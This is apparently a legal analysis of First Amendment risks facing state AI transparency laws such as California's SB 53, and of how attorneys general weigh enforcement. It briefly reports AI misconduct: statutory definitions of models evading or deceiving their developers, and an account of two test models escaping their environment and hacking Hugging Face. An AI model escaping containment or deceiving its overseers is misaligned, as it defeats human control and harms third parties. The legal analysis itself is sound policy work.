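# First Amendment litigation risk and the enforcement of AI transparency laws

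## What the AI transparency laws require and how courts judge compelled speech

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that require developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety documents and report serious incidents to the state. California acted first, with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, commonly known as SB 53. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, and Illinois with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315. In each state, the attorney general enforces the main duties and must go to court to collect a penalty.

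The First Amendment limits AI transparency laws because its guarantee of free speech includes a right not to speak. Federal courts have blocked several state laws that required technology companies to publish reports about their own services. If an attorney general brings the first case under a new AI law, the court could therefore strike down the disclosure requirement as well as deny the penalty. Whether attorneys general hold back for that reason depends first on what the statutes require and how judges evaluate those requirements.

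### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm DLA Piper predicted in *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) that it would be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the country. The idea is to gather evidence before writing stricter rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes a bargain in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check the companies' claims. The think tank AEI defends the same choice in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. But because SB 53 sets no safety limit that a model must meet and works almost entirely through documents and statements, it is exposed to free-speech challenges that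 a ban on a dangerous product would not face.

California's SB 53 covers few companies. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

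Most of the duties depend on the definition of "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

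A large frontier developer must write a safety framework, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework", publish it on its website and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests for them, what mitigations it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The company decides what to say about each topic, but the state can penalize it for departing from what it wrote. The company must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

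Developers must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. Every report must include plain product facts: the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and other steps they took under the framework. A system card, the technical document that many labs already release with a model, meets the requirement if it contains all this information. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years.

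Two further duties require developers to report to the state, not to the public. A large developer must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Both kinds of filing are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish only anonymized, aggregated information about incidents.

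The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow and covers four kinds of event. The first is unauthorized access to, or alteration or theft of, a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes. The third is a developer's loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test built to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. That incident fell outside California's disclosure rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), and OpenAI revealed it voluntarily.

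SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A separate chapter protects employees who work on these risks when they report dangers or violations.

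SB 53 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. It applies when a large developer fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general may sue to recover the penalty. The Office of Emergency Services receives the reports but cannot fine anyone under this provision, and competitors, customers and advocacy groups cannot sue for the penalty. Employees can bring their own actions under the whistleblower chapter. Smaller frontier developers have duties too, but the penalty clause does not mention them. If the attorney general does not act, compliance with the law's main duties depends on the companies' goodwill and on publicity.

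The legislature seems to have left this text unchanged in 2026. After the Hugging Face episode, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, but The Next Web noted that the session was in its final days. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists two AI auditing laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, among the session's main results. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), they regulate auditors by setting criteria for designating independent verification organizations and requiring auditors to register from 2029. In November, Ziosi and colleagues still wrote that California had yet to secure adequate reporting of serious incidents, which would be odd if OpenAI's amendment had passed.

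### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and on March 27, 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced the entire text. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and adopted California's revenue threshold for large developers. The new text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats SB 53's duties almost word for word and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours after the developer determines, or has enough facts to reasonably believe, that one has occurred. It also requires the framework to describe the company's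 practices "in detail", a phrase that SB 53 lacks. The larger difference is that the act gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026) explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. That office may consider extra reporting or publication requirements. It will also collect a disclosure statement from each large developer every two years, including details of who owns the company, and can itself fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file. The attorney general still handles suits over the framework, the reports and false statements.

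Illinois became the third state to enact such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Its definitions and thresholds closely track those of the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) stress in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that, unlike the other two laws, it requires a large developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the engrossed bill, meaning the text as its first chamber passed it. In that version, the audit and framework duties both begin on January 1, 2028, a year after large developers must start filing disclosure statements. The developer must publish a summary of the audit's findings and a redacted copy of the report. Incident reports must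 go to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency within 72 hours. Skipping the audit counts as a violation, the penalties match New York's, and only the attorney general may sue for them.

California's law is thus the only one of the three in force in 2026. Until New York's takes effect, any enforcement case would have to come from California.

### Why an order to publish counts as compelled speech

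The right not to speak goes back to *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), in which the Supreme Court held that public schools could not force children to salute the flag. *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988) did the most to extend that right to statements of fact. North Carolina had required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of their past collections had reached the charities. The state argued that the requirement covered only facts, not opinions. The Court struck it down, reasoning that making people say something they otherwise would not say changes the content of their speech, whether the addition is a fact or a belief. It added that North Carolina could publish the fundraisers' financial filings itself.

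The First Amendment's limits on compelled speech also protect companies. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) argues that when a government compels a company to publish information about its products, it regulates the company's speech, so the law has to pass some level of First Amendment scrutiny. The Supreme Court has never drawn a clear line between routine reporting and compelled speech. A legislature may see a safety framework as routine reporting, like the injury logs and securities filings that governments often require and companies seldom contest on free-speech grounds. But a company with good lawyers can usually make a serious argument that a new law goes beyond routine reporting and unconstitutionally compels speech.

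### The three tests

Strict scrutiny is the starting point for any law that regulates speech because of its content, which by definition includes an order to publish particular information. Under the modern test for speech, stated in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. This normally means that no less restrictive measure would serve that interest. Laws occasionally survive. In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), the Court upheld a rule against judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money. But survival is rare enough that lawyers on both sides treat a finding that strict scrutiny applies as nearly decisive against the law.

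Commercial speech gets less protection. The Supreme Court gave it almost none until 1976, when it struck down Virginia's ban on pharmacists advertising drug prices. Four years later, in *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corp. v. Public Service Commission*, it set out the intermediate test that courts still use. To save energy, New York's utility regulator had banned electric companies from running ads that promoted electricity use. Under the Court's test, commercial speech that is misleading or concerns unlawful activity gets no protection. To restrict other commercial speech, the government must show that it has a substantial interest and that its rule directly advances that interest and is no more extensive than necessary. New York met the first two requirements but failed the last, because the ban also stopped utilities from promoting devices that would have saved energy. The Court later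 relaxed "necessary" to mean a reasonable fit between the rule and its goal, so the government need not choose the least restrictive option.

Commercial speech is, at its core, speech that proposes a transaction, such as an advertisement. In harder cases, courts consider whether the speech takes the form of an advertisement, whether it refers to a product and whether the speaker has an economic motive. Sokhansanj and Arnold observe that courts disagree about how far the category extends beyond these settings. The disagreement matters for documents that a company would not write to sell something. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind federal trial judges in California, found that the reports covered by a state law on content moderation were not commercial speech, and so applied strict scrutiny to the law.

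The third and most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, ran an advertisement offering to represent women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, and promised that clients who recovered nothing would owe no legal fees. He did not mention that they might still owe court costs, which many readers would not have distinguished from fees. Ohio disciplined him for the omission, and the Supreme Court upheld that part of the discipline. The Court reasoned that because the law protects commercial speech mainly for the information it gives to customers, an advertiser has only a minimal interest in withholding a fact about his own services. The government may therefore require a purely factual and uncontroversial disclosure, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to its interest and is not unjustified or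 unduly burdensome.

Most disclosure laws reviewed under *Zauderer* survive, but some fail. San Francisco once required health warnings to fill a fifth of each advertisement for sugary drinks. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit applied *Zauderer* and still blocked the ordinance, because the city had not justified a warning that large.

A hypothetical rule shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a state requires every company that sells electric scooters to post on its website each year the number of battery fires customers reported for each model. The legislature wants buyers to be able to compare models. No seller has advertised anything false about fires.

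Under *Zauderer* the state very probably wins. The count is a fact about the seller's own product, publishing one web page a year is a small burden, and a comparison of fire counts has an obvious relation to buyers' safety. Under *Central Hudson* the case could go either way. Fire safety is a substantial interest, but the state would need some evidence that buyers would use the figures, and the sellers would point out that a raw count makes the best-selling scooter look like the most dangerous one. A judge might also ask why the state did not limit the rule to models with a known defect. Under strict scrutiny the state very probably loses, because it could collect the fire reports and put them on a government website without making any seller speak. North Carolina's rule failed in *Riley* for the same reason. Because the same rule can survive or fail depending on the test, each side in a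 real lawsuit spends much of its effort arguing about which test applies.

### *NIFLA v. Becerra* and the word "uncontroversial"

For three decades, courts mostly treated "factual and uncontroversial" as a single idea, meaning roughly that nobody seriously disputed the truth of the statement. That changed with *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*) in 2018.

The case concerned crisis pregnancy centers, which generally oppose abortion and counsel women against it. California required licensed centers to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost family planning, prenatal care and abortion, with a telephone number. Although the notice was accurate, the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the centers were likely to win. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, said *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice concerned the state's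 services rather than the centers' own, and because it concerned abortion, which he called "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". He found that the requirement would fail even intermediate scrutiny, since California could have run an advertising campaign instead. A second notice required unlicensed centers to say that they were unlicensed. The Court found this requirement unjustified and unduly burdensome even if *Zauderer* applied, partly because a center in Los Angeles might have to print the notice in as many as thirteen languages.

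A true statement could now count as controversial because of its subject. The majority tried to limit the effect by saying it did not question long-accepted health and safety warnings, or purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. Justice Stephen Breyer warned in dissent that the majority's reasoning would put much ordinary disclosure law in doubt.

Lower courts have not settled what makes a disclosure controversial. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld an ordinance requiring retailers to warn that a phone carried in a pocket might exceed federal guidelines for radio-frequency exposure. The court accepted that people disagreed about the danger but found that the ordinance did not make retailers take sides in a heated political dispute. Later panels interpreted controversy more broadly. Sokhansanj and Arnold point to cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical that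 forms in some cooked foods, and about the weedkiller glyphosate. Courts blocked both because scientists disagreed about the risk, without requiring a political dispute. On that reading, almost any warning about an uncertain danger is open to challenge, and catastrophic risk from AI is more uncertain than the risk from either chemical.

In Sokhansanj and Arnold's reading of these results, judges seem wary of disclosures that suggest a product is harmful or that undercut the company's own message, and more accepting of those that simply tell users how it works. They note that this is not a formal rule. The pattern fits most of the cases, but the phone ordinance is an exception, since its radiation warning plainly undercuts the seller's message.

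### Does *Zauderer* reach beyond misleading advertising?

A second dispute is over whether the lenient test applies only to disclosure laws meant to prevent deception. Some judges, and many companies that challenge disclosure laws, conclude that it does. Zauderer's advertisement was misleading, and the Supreme Court described Ohio's interest as preventing the deception of consumers. The Court applied the test again in *Milavetz, Gallop & Milavetz v. United States* (2010), which also dealt with misleading advertisements, for debt relief. If the test is limited in this way, a law meant to protect public health, or simply to inform the public, would have to satisfy at least *Central Hudson*.

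Most courts apply *Zauderer*'s lenient test even when a disclosure doesn't correct a deception. In 2014, the full federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld labels showing the country where meat came from, though nobody had accused meat sellers of lying. This seems to be the better view. The Supreme Court was lenient in 1985 because a seller has little legitimate interest in keeping facts about the product from customers, and that is true whether or not the seller has misled anyone. The passage in *NIFLA* about health and safety warnings also supports this view, because many such warnings correct no false claim. Some courts take a middle position and treat *Zauderer* as an exception within *Central Hudson*. If a disclosure fails the lenient test, they try the intermediate one. A few start with the intermediate test and, if the law passes, don't decide whether *Zauderer* applies only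 to disclosures that correct deception.

Sokhansanj and Arnold call the narrow view a minority position, but it has some influence. In March 2026 a federal judge in California, ruling on xAI's challenge to the state's training-data disclosure law, chose *Central Hudson* partly because the Supreme Court had rarely applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. In SB 53's findings, the legislature discussed public trust, accountability and timely information for the government, but hardly mentioned deceived customers. If the narrow view prevailed, California would struggle to claim *Zauderer*'s lenient test for SB 53's publication duties.

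### How a challenge reaches a judge

A company can raise the First Amendment as a defense after the attorney general sues it, or it can bring a pre-enforcement suit, which asks a court to block a law before the state has enforced it against that company. The Constitution generally shields states themselves from such suits in federal court, but under *Ex parte Young* (1908) a plaintiff can sue the responsible official for an order against enforcement. This is why so many of the cases name a California attorney general, Xavier Becerra until 2021 and Rob Bonta after him. The company can sue without first breaking the law, but it must show that it intends to do something the First Amendment arguably protects, that the law arguably forbids it, and that there is a credible threat of enforcement. An attorney general can weaken the claim of a credible threat by formally disclaiming any plan to enforce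 the law.

The plaintiff must also choose how much of the law to challenge. In an as-applied challenge, it argues that the law is invalid in its own situation, for example because the state demands a particular statement that the company disputes. If it wins, the law stays in force for everyone else. In a facial challenge, it argues that the law is invalid in general. In free-speech cases, the plaintiff can win a facial challenge by showing that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial in number relative to its legitimate ones. This is still difficult, but easier than in most other fields, where the plaintiff must show that the law is invalid in every application. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent back facial challenges to Florida and Texas social media laws because the lower courts had considered only the most prominent applications. SB 53 has many separate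 duties and a severability clause that preserves whatever a court does not strike down, which gives the state some protection against a facial challenge.

Full litigation takes years, so plaintiffs usually ask at the outset for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops enforcement while the case is pending. The judge weighs whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether it will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, how the hardships on each side compare, and what the public interest requires. In First Amendment cases, a plaintiff that satisfies the first factor tends to satisfy the others too. The Supreme Court has held since 1976 that losing the freedom of speech even briefly is an irreparable injury, and courts see little public interest in enforcing a law that is probably unconstitutional. In the Ninth Circuit, the company need only make a colorable claim that the law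 infringes its speech, and the state then bears the burden of justifying the law.

A preliminary injunction can stop a state from enforcing a law within months, on a thin record and without a trial. *NIFLA* itself was a ruling on a preliminary injunction. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), federal courts should generally grant injunctions no broader than the plaintiffs need, so an order protecting one AI developer might leave the attorney general free to enforce the law against another. But either side can immediately appeal the grant or denial of a preliminary injunction. If the appeals court ruled for the developer, that freedom would be of little use to the state, because every federal trial judge in the circuit would have to follow the court's reasoning.

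## How the risk of losing in court enters an attorney general's decision

A developer sued under a law such as SB 53 may argue that the duty it allegedly violated is unconstitutional. If the court agrees, the state can lose the ability to enforce that duty against any developer, whereas a finding that the developer complied would end only that case.

### What a first case puts at risk

The damage from a loss depends on which court rules and how broadly. A trial judge's opinion binds no other judge, and an attorney general who loses at that stage can contain the loss by not appealing. But if the attorney general wins at trial, the company can appeal, and a published opinion from a California appeals court binds every trial court in the state. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, appealed to the Ninth Circuit after a judge refused to block AB 2013, California's training-data disclosure law. According to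 Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, a broad ruling for the company could also undermine SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The ruling would not bind judges in New York or Illinois, which are in other circuits, but any developer sued under New York's RAISE Act, a near-copy of SB 53, would cite it.

A loss would also end any compliance the law was producing without enforcement. Companies often obey a law that nobody has enforced, because obeying is cheaper than a lawsuit. In *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, the law professor Eric Goldman observed that other major internet services apparently planned to comply with California's law on content-moderation reports until X Corp. challenged it. An attorney general who brings the first case under a law therefore risks losing that compliance in order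 to win a penalty against one company. With SB 53 the risk may be smaller than it looks, since several of the largest labs published safety frameworks before any law required them and might continue to do so. Developers that publish only because the law requires it would be the most likely to stop.

A state that loses may also have to pay the other side's legal fees. Each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers, but a federal statute, 42 U.S.C. § 1988, allows the judge to award the "prevailing party" a reasonable attorney's fee in certain civil rights suits. These include suits under § 1983, the law that companies typically use to challenge state officials in federal court. California, for example, agreed to pay legal fees when it settled with X Corp.

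The Supreme Court's *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025) made attorney's fee awards harder to get. Virginia drivers had challenged a statute that suspended their licenses for unpaid court fines. They won a preliminary injunction in December 2018, but the legislature repealed the statute in April 2020, before a final judgment. The Court held 7–2 that the drivers had not prevailed, and so could not collect fees, because no court had conclusively resolved their claim and granted lasting relief. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noted in dissent that all eleven federal appeals courts to consider the issue had allowed fees for at least some preliminary injunctions. Plaintiffs can still collect fees after a final judgment or a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce.

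*Lackey* makes an early defeat cheaper for a state. If a court temporarily blocks a disclosure law, the legislature can repeal or rewrite it before final judgment, and the state will probably not owe the challengers' attorney's fees. The drivers who sued in *Lackey* warned that governments would do this on purpose, but the Court considered that risk speculative and limited to a few kinds of cases. An attorney general cannot repeal a statute alone, so avoiding fees this way depends on the legislature.

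Section 1988 also matters less when the state sues first, because it covers suits brought to enforce civil rights. A company that defeats the state's penalty case with a First Amendment defense would not ordinarily recover attorney's fees under it. Fees are probably the smallest part of the loss anyway, since a state can pay a few lawyers more easily than it can replace a disclosure law.

### The choice as a calculation

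The risk of losing could lead an attorney general to leave a usable law unenforced. Suppose an attorney general has evidence that a developer broke a new transparency law and could also sue over the same conduct under an older one. In California the older law would usually be the Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A fraud claim under it carries less constitutional risk, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. But the claim may fit the facts less well, since a company that published no safety framework may not have misled anyone.

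Let *p* be the chance that the new statute survives a First Amendment challenge, *V* the value of winning under it, *L* the cost of a ruling that strikes it down, and *A* the value of a suit under the older law. The attorney general should file under the new statute if

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *A*

In an invented example, *V* is 10, *L* is 20 and *A* is 5. *L* is twice *V* because a loss would free every developer from the duty, while a win penalizes only one. If *p* is 0.7, filing under the new statute is worth 7 − 6 = 1, so the attorney general uses the older law, which is worth 5. If *p* is 0.9, filing under the new statute is worth 9 − 2 = 7, so the attorney general uses it. The two options are equal when *p* is 25/30, or about 0.83, so an attorney general who puts *p* at 0.8 would still use the older law.

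A large enough loss can deter enforcement even when it is very unlikely. Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation told Transformer that SpaceXAI would probably not win, but that a ruling in its favor could close off "a whole avenue of public transparency". With *p* at 0.95 and the other values unchanged, the attorney general would hold back only if *L* exceeded 90, nine times the value of a win. Someone might accept a figure that high if they think the future of all AI disclosure law depends on one case, but not if they expect a court to strike down a single clause.

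The formula assumes that nobody will challenge the statute unless the attorney general uses it. If companies will sue anyway, the state risks the loss whichever law the attorney general chooses. Filing under the new statute is still worth *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L*, but a suit under the older law is now worth only *A* − (1 − *p*)*L*. Because the expected loss is the same in both cases, the attorney general needs to compare only *pV* and *A*. At *p* = 0.7, *pV* is 7 and *A* is 5, so the attorney general should file under the new statute. If a company's suit is possible but not certain, the attorney general in this example should file under the new statute when the probability of that suit exceeds two-thirds.

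A pending case can make it worth waiting. Suppose another court will soon rule on a similar law, with a three-in-four chance that the ruling raises *p* from 0.7 to 0.9 and a one-in-four chance that it lowers *p* to 0.1. An attorney general who waits can file under the new statute after a favorable ruling, for a value of 7, or under the older law after an unfavorable one, for a value of 5. The average is 6.5, which is better than suing under the older law now if the delay reduces that value by less than 1.5. SpaceXAI's appeal put California's attorney general in roughly this position.

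Attorneys general cannot measure any of these values with much confidence, and their goals may differ. One who expects to leave office soon might care more about a prominent first case than about whether a successor can still enforce the statute.

### Why restraint may not keep the law out of court

The strongest reason to doubt that caution helps an attorney general is that a company can sue before any enforcement. xAI filed its challenge to AB 2013 on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect, so restraint in enforcing the law would not have prevented the suit. A company that sues first can also challenge the provision that looks weakest and pick the court it prefers.

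An attorney general who sues before a developer challenges the law can choose the defendant and the duty at issue. A developer that published nothing, or made a plainly false statement about its safety tests, is a less sympathetic defendant than one that disagrees with the state about how much detail a framework needs. The developer can still argue that the whole law is invalid, but a judge faced with a flagrant violation might well uphold the one duty at issue and leave the others for a later case.

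An attorney general who files first can also keep the dispute out of federal court. Under *Younger* abstention, named after *Younger v. Harris* (1971), federal courts generally refuse to interfere with an enforcement case already under way in state court. The doctrine began with criminal prosecutions and now also covers civil suits that resemble them, involve an important state interest and let the defendant raise federal objections.

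The Ninth Circuit's *Yelp Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) shows how much the doctrine can help a state. Yelp, the review website, had posted a notice on crisis pregnancy centers' pages saying that the centers typically provided limited medical services and might not have licensed medical professionals on site. It replaced the notice after 24 attorneys general objected. Months later one of them, Ken Paxton of Texas, announced that he would sue over the original wording. Yelp sued first, in federal court in California, alleging retaliation for its speech. Paxton filed in a Texas court the next day.

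The Ninth Circuit nevertheless upheld the dismissal of Yelp's suit. A state case counts as ongoing if it begins before "any proceedings of substance on the merits" in the federal one, so Paxton had filed in time. Yelp relied on an exception for state cases brought in bad faith, but the judges said a weak or even unconstitutional case does not qualify unless its lack of merit is so obvious that it shows the state had no legitimate purpose.

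A penalty suit under SB 53 would very likely qualify for abstention. In the Ninth Circuit's *Bristol-Myers Squibb Company v. Clare Connors* (2020), Hawaii had sued the makers of the drug Plavix for allegedly concealing that it worked less well in people with a certain genetic variation. The companies complained that the state was using enormous penalties to make them take sides in a scientific dispute, and an AI developer might make a similar complaint about catastrophic risk. The court refused to examine the state's case more closely just because it involved speech. It considered only whether the suit belonged to the general class of enforcement actions, and found that it did because an attorney general had brought it to seek civil penalties.

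Other federal courts may be less willing to abstain. The companies' petition to the Supreme Court, reproduced in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Bristol-Myers Squibb Co. v. Connors*, asserted that eight other appeals courts examine the particular state case before abstaining. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2021. If the companies were right, an attorney general in New York or Illinois may not be able to count on the same treatment as one in California.

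The choice of court matters especially in California, where state judges treat Ninth Circuit opinions on the First Amendment as persuasive but not binding. In state court, the attorney general could therefore defend SB 53 without first having to distinguish the Ninth Circuit's 2024 ruling on content-moderation reports. A company also cannot normally move a state-law case to federal court just because it has a federal defense.

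Abstention has limits. It only moves the constitutional argument to state court, which may also accept it, and the US Supreme Court may then review the decision. Abstention is unavailable once a federal judge has done substantial work on the merits, for example by granting a preliminary injunction. It also applies only to the company that the state is suing. In *Doran v. Salem Inn* (1975), three bars challenged a town's ban on topless dancing in federal court. The Supreme Court held that the bar facing prosecution could not proceed there but let the other two continue. If California sued one AI developer, another could still ask a federal judge to block the law.

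Under *Younger*, an attorney general who expects a challenge is, on balance, better off filing in state court before the company sues in federal court, or very soon after, than waiting to litigate there.

### How silence can weaken a company's standing

A company that sues before a law is enforced against it must show a credible threat of enforcement to establish standing, which requires an actual or imminent injury. This gives an attorney general who prefers to wait a procedural advantage, because saying nothing about the law leaves the company with less evidence of a threat.

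The Ninth Circuit (2025) held that the plaintiffs lacked standing to challenge a new Nevada law against intimidating election officials because they had no concrete plan to do anything the law arguably prohibited. Their main evidence of a threat of enforcement was a tweet Nevada's attorney general posted in 2020, before the law existed.

Leaving a law unenforced probably does less to shield it from a court challenge when the law requires disclosure than when it restricts speech. The Nevada plaintiffs had to describe something forbidden that they intended to say, whereas a large frontier developer need only show that SB 53 requires it to publish a framework it would rather not publish. Courts have also allowed challenges to laws under which nobody had ever been prosecuted, so a lack of past cases does not settle whether a developer can sue.

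Judges may count an attorney general's silence as part of the threat of enforcement. In *Peace Ranch, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), a case about a California limit on rent increases, the Ninth Circuit held that the landlord had standing partly because the attorney general refused to disavow enforcement. Withdrawing an earlier statement may not help much either. Idaho's attorney general withdrew a letter interpreting the state's abortion law, but in 2024 the Ninth Circuit let the doctors' suit continue because he had not disavowed the interpretation itself and remained free to enforce it.

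An attorney general could reliably avoid the risk of losing in court only by renouncing enforcement, at least for a time. That would give up most of the law's value, because developers that comply only for fear of a penalty would have less reason to comply.

### What *First Choice* means for subpoenas

An attorney general who wants a company's internal records before suing usually subpoenas them. In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026), the Supreme Court made some subpoenas easier to challenge. The case was called *First Choice v. Platkin* until Jennifer Davenport succeeded Matthew Platkin as New Jersey's attorney general.

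First Choice is a religious nonprofit that counsels pregnant women and does not provide abortions. In 2023 Platkin subpoenaed 28 categories of its documents, including records that would identify most of its donors. His theory was that its fundraising might have misled donors about whether it offered abortions, though his office had received no complaints about the group. First Choice sued in federal court. The lower courts dismissed the suit, reasoning that First Choice had suffered no injury because no state court had yet ordered it to hand over the records.

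On April 29, 2026, all nine justices disagreed. They held that a demand for donors' names discourages people from associating with a group as soon as the state makes it, and for as long as it remains outstanding. This was true even though New Jersey needed a court order to enforce the subpoena.

The Supreme Court decided only that First Choice could sue, not that the subpoena was unconstitutional, and it relied on a long series of cases about membership and donor lists. A request for an AI lab's test results does not seek donors' names, so the lab would have to show that the request itself burdened its speech or its association with others. The law firm King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women’s Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) tells companies that they may now have more leverage to narrow such demands, but concedes that the ruling's reach beyond the First Amendment is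 undeveloped. The firm expects that regulators may respond by drafting demands more carefully.

*First Choice* also leaves open the possibility of *Younger* abstention. New Jersey sued in state court soon after First Choice sued in federal court, but the attorney general never argued for abstention, so the justices did not decide whether it applied.

For an AI transparency law, the greater danger of a subpoena is that it could help a company challenge the law itself. If the company only defeats the subpoena, the state doesn't get the documents, but the statute survives. A subpoena that cites SB 53, however, would give the company good evidence of a credible threat of enforcement, and so a better chance of challenging SB 53 before the attorney general has chosen a case. California can detect some violations without a subpoena, because frameworks and transparency reports are public and anyone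 can see that one is missing. Proving that a company broke its own framework would be much harder without internal records.

### What officials and scholars have said

No attorney general or former official seems to have said publicly that fear of a First Amendment loss held back a case under an AI transparency law. The closest comment from a scholar is Goldman's. After the Ninth Circuit blocked the content-moderation reports in 2024, a separate duty to post terms of service remained in force. Goldman thought this duty also had serious constitutional defects, and wrote that California's attorney general "should tread cautiously" in enforcing it. Goldman was a critic who had warned the legislature against the law, and his remark is not evidence that the attorney general followed the advice.

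Ben Rashkovich is senior counsel at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which filed a brief supporting California against SpaceXAI. He told Transformer that the cost of legal challenges like SpaceXAI's is significant and that repeated requests for injunctions could leave AI laws "pausing or possibly unpausing unpredictably". He was describing the effect on the laws and did not claim that litigation makes enforcers reluctant.

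Attorneys general have been more open about legal fees. In *Lackey*, Georgia and 20 other states filed a brief supporting Virginia, so their attorneys general probably see fee awards as a cost worth fighting. California, New York and Illinois did not join, and the brief does not show that fees have stopped anyone from enforcing a law.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has publicly signaled that he intends to enforce the state's new AI laws. Cease, Weaver and colleagues (2025) reported in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that he planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce them. The same staff could also build cases under older statutes, so the plan does not show which law he would use.

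The lack of any admission that the risk of losing affects enforcement is weak evidence either way, and an attorney general's conduct is a better guide. The same office has to defend the statute in court, and any company could quote an attorney general's admitted doubts in its brief.

### What cautious enforcement would look like

If attorneys general are slow to enforce these laws because they might lose in court, we would expect to see four kinds of conduct. Each could also have another cause, and only the details can help show which cause is more likely.

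1. The attorney general brings no claims under the new statute, even when there is good public evidence of a violation. A shortage of staff or proof would produce the same inactivity. Caution should be uneven, however, and strongest for duties that make companies publish contestable statements about risk.

2. The attorney general uses older law against conduct that the new statute covers. A complaint that alleges only fraud under the Unfair Competition Law, on facts that also fit SB 53, would support the hypothesis. A complaint that calls a practice "unlawful" under that law because it violates SB 53 would not, since the court would still have to decide whether SB 53 is valid.

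3. When a company sues first, the attorney general agrees not to enforce the law for a while. This delays a ruling and avoids an early injunction. It can also be ordinary housekeeping, particularly if the legislature is about to amend the law.

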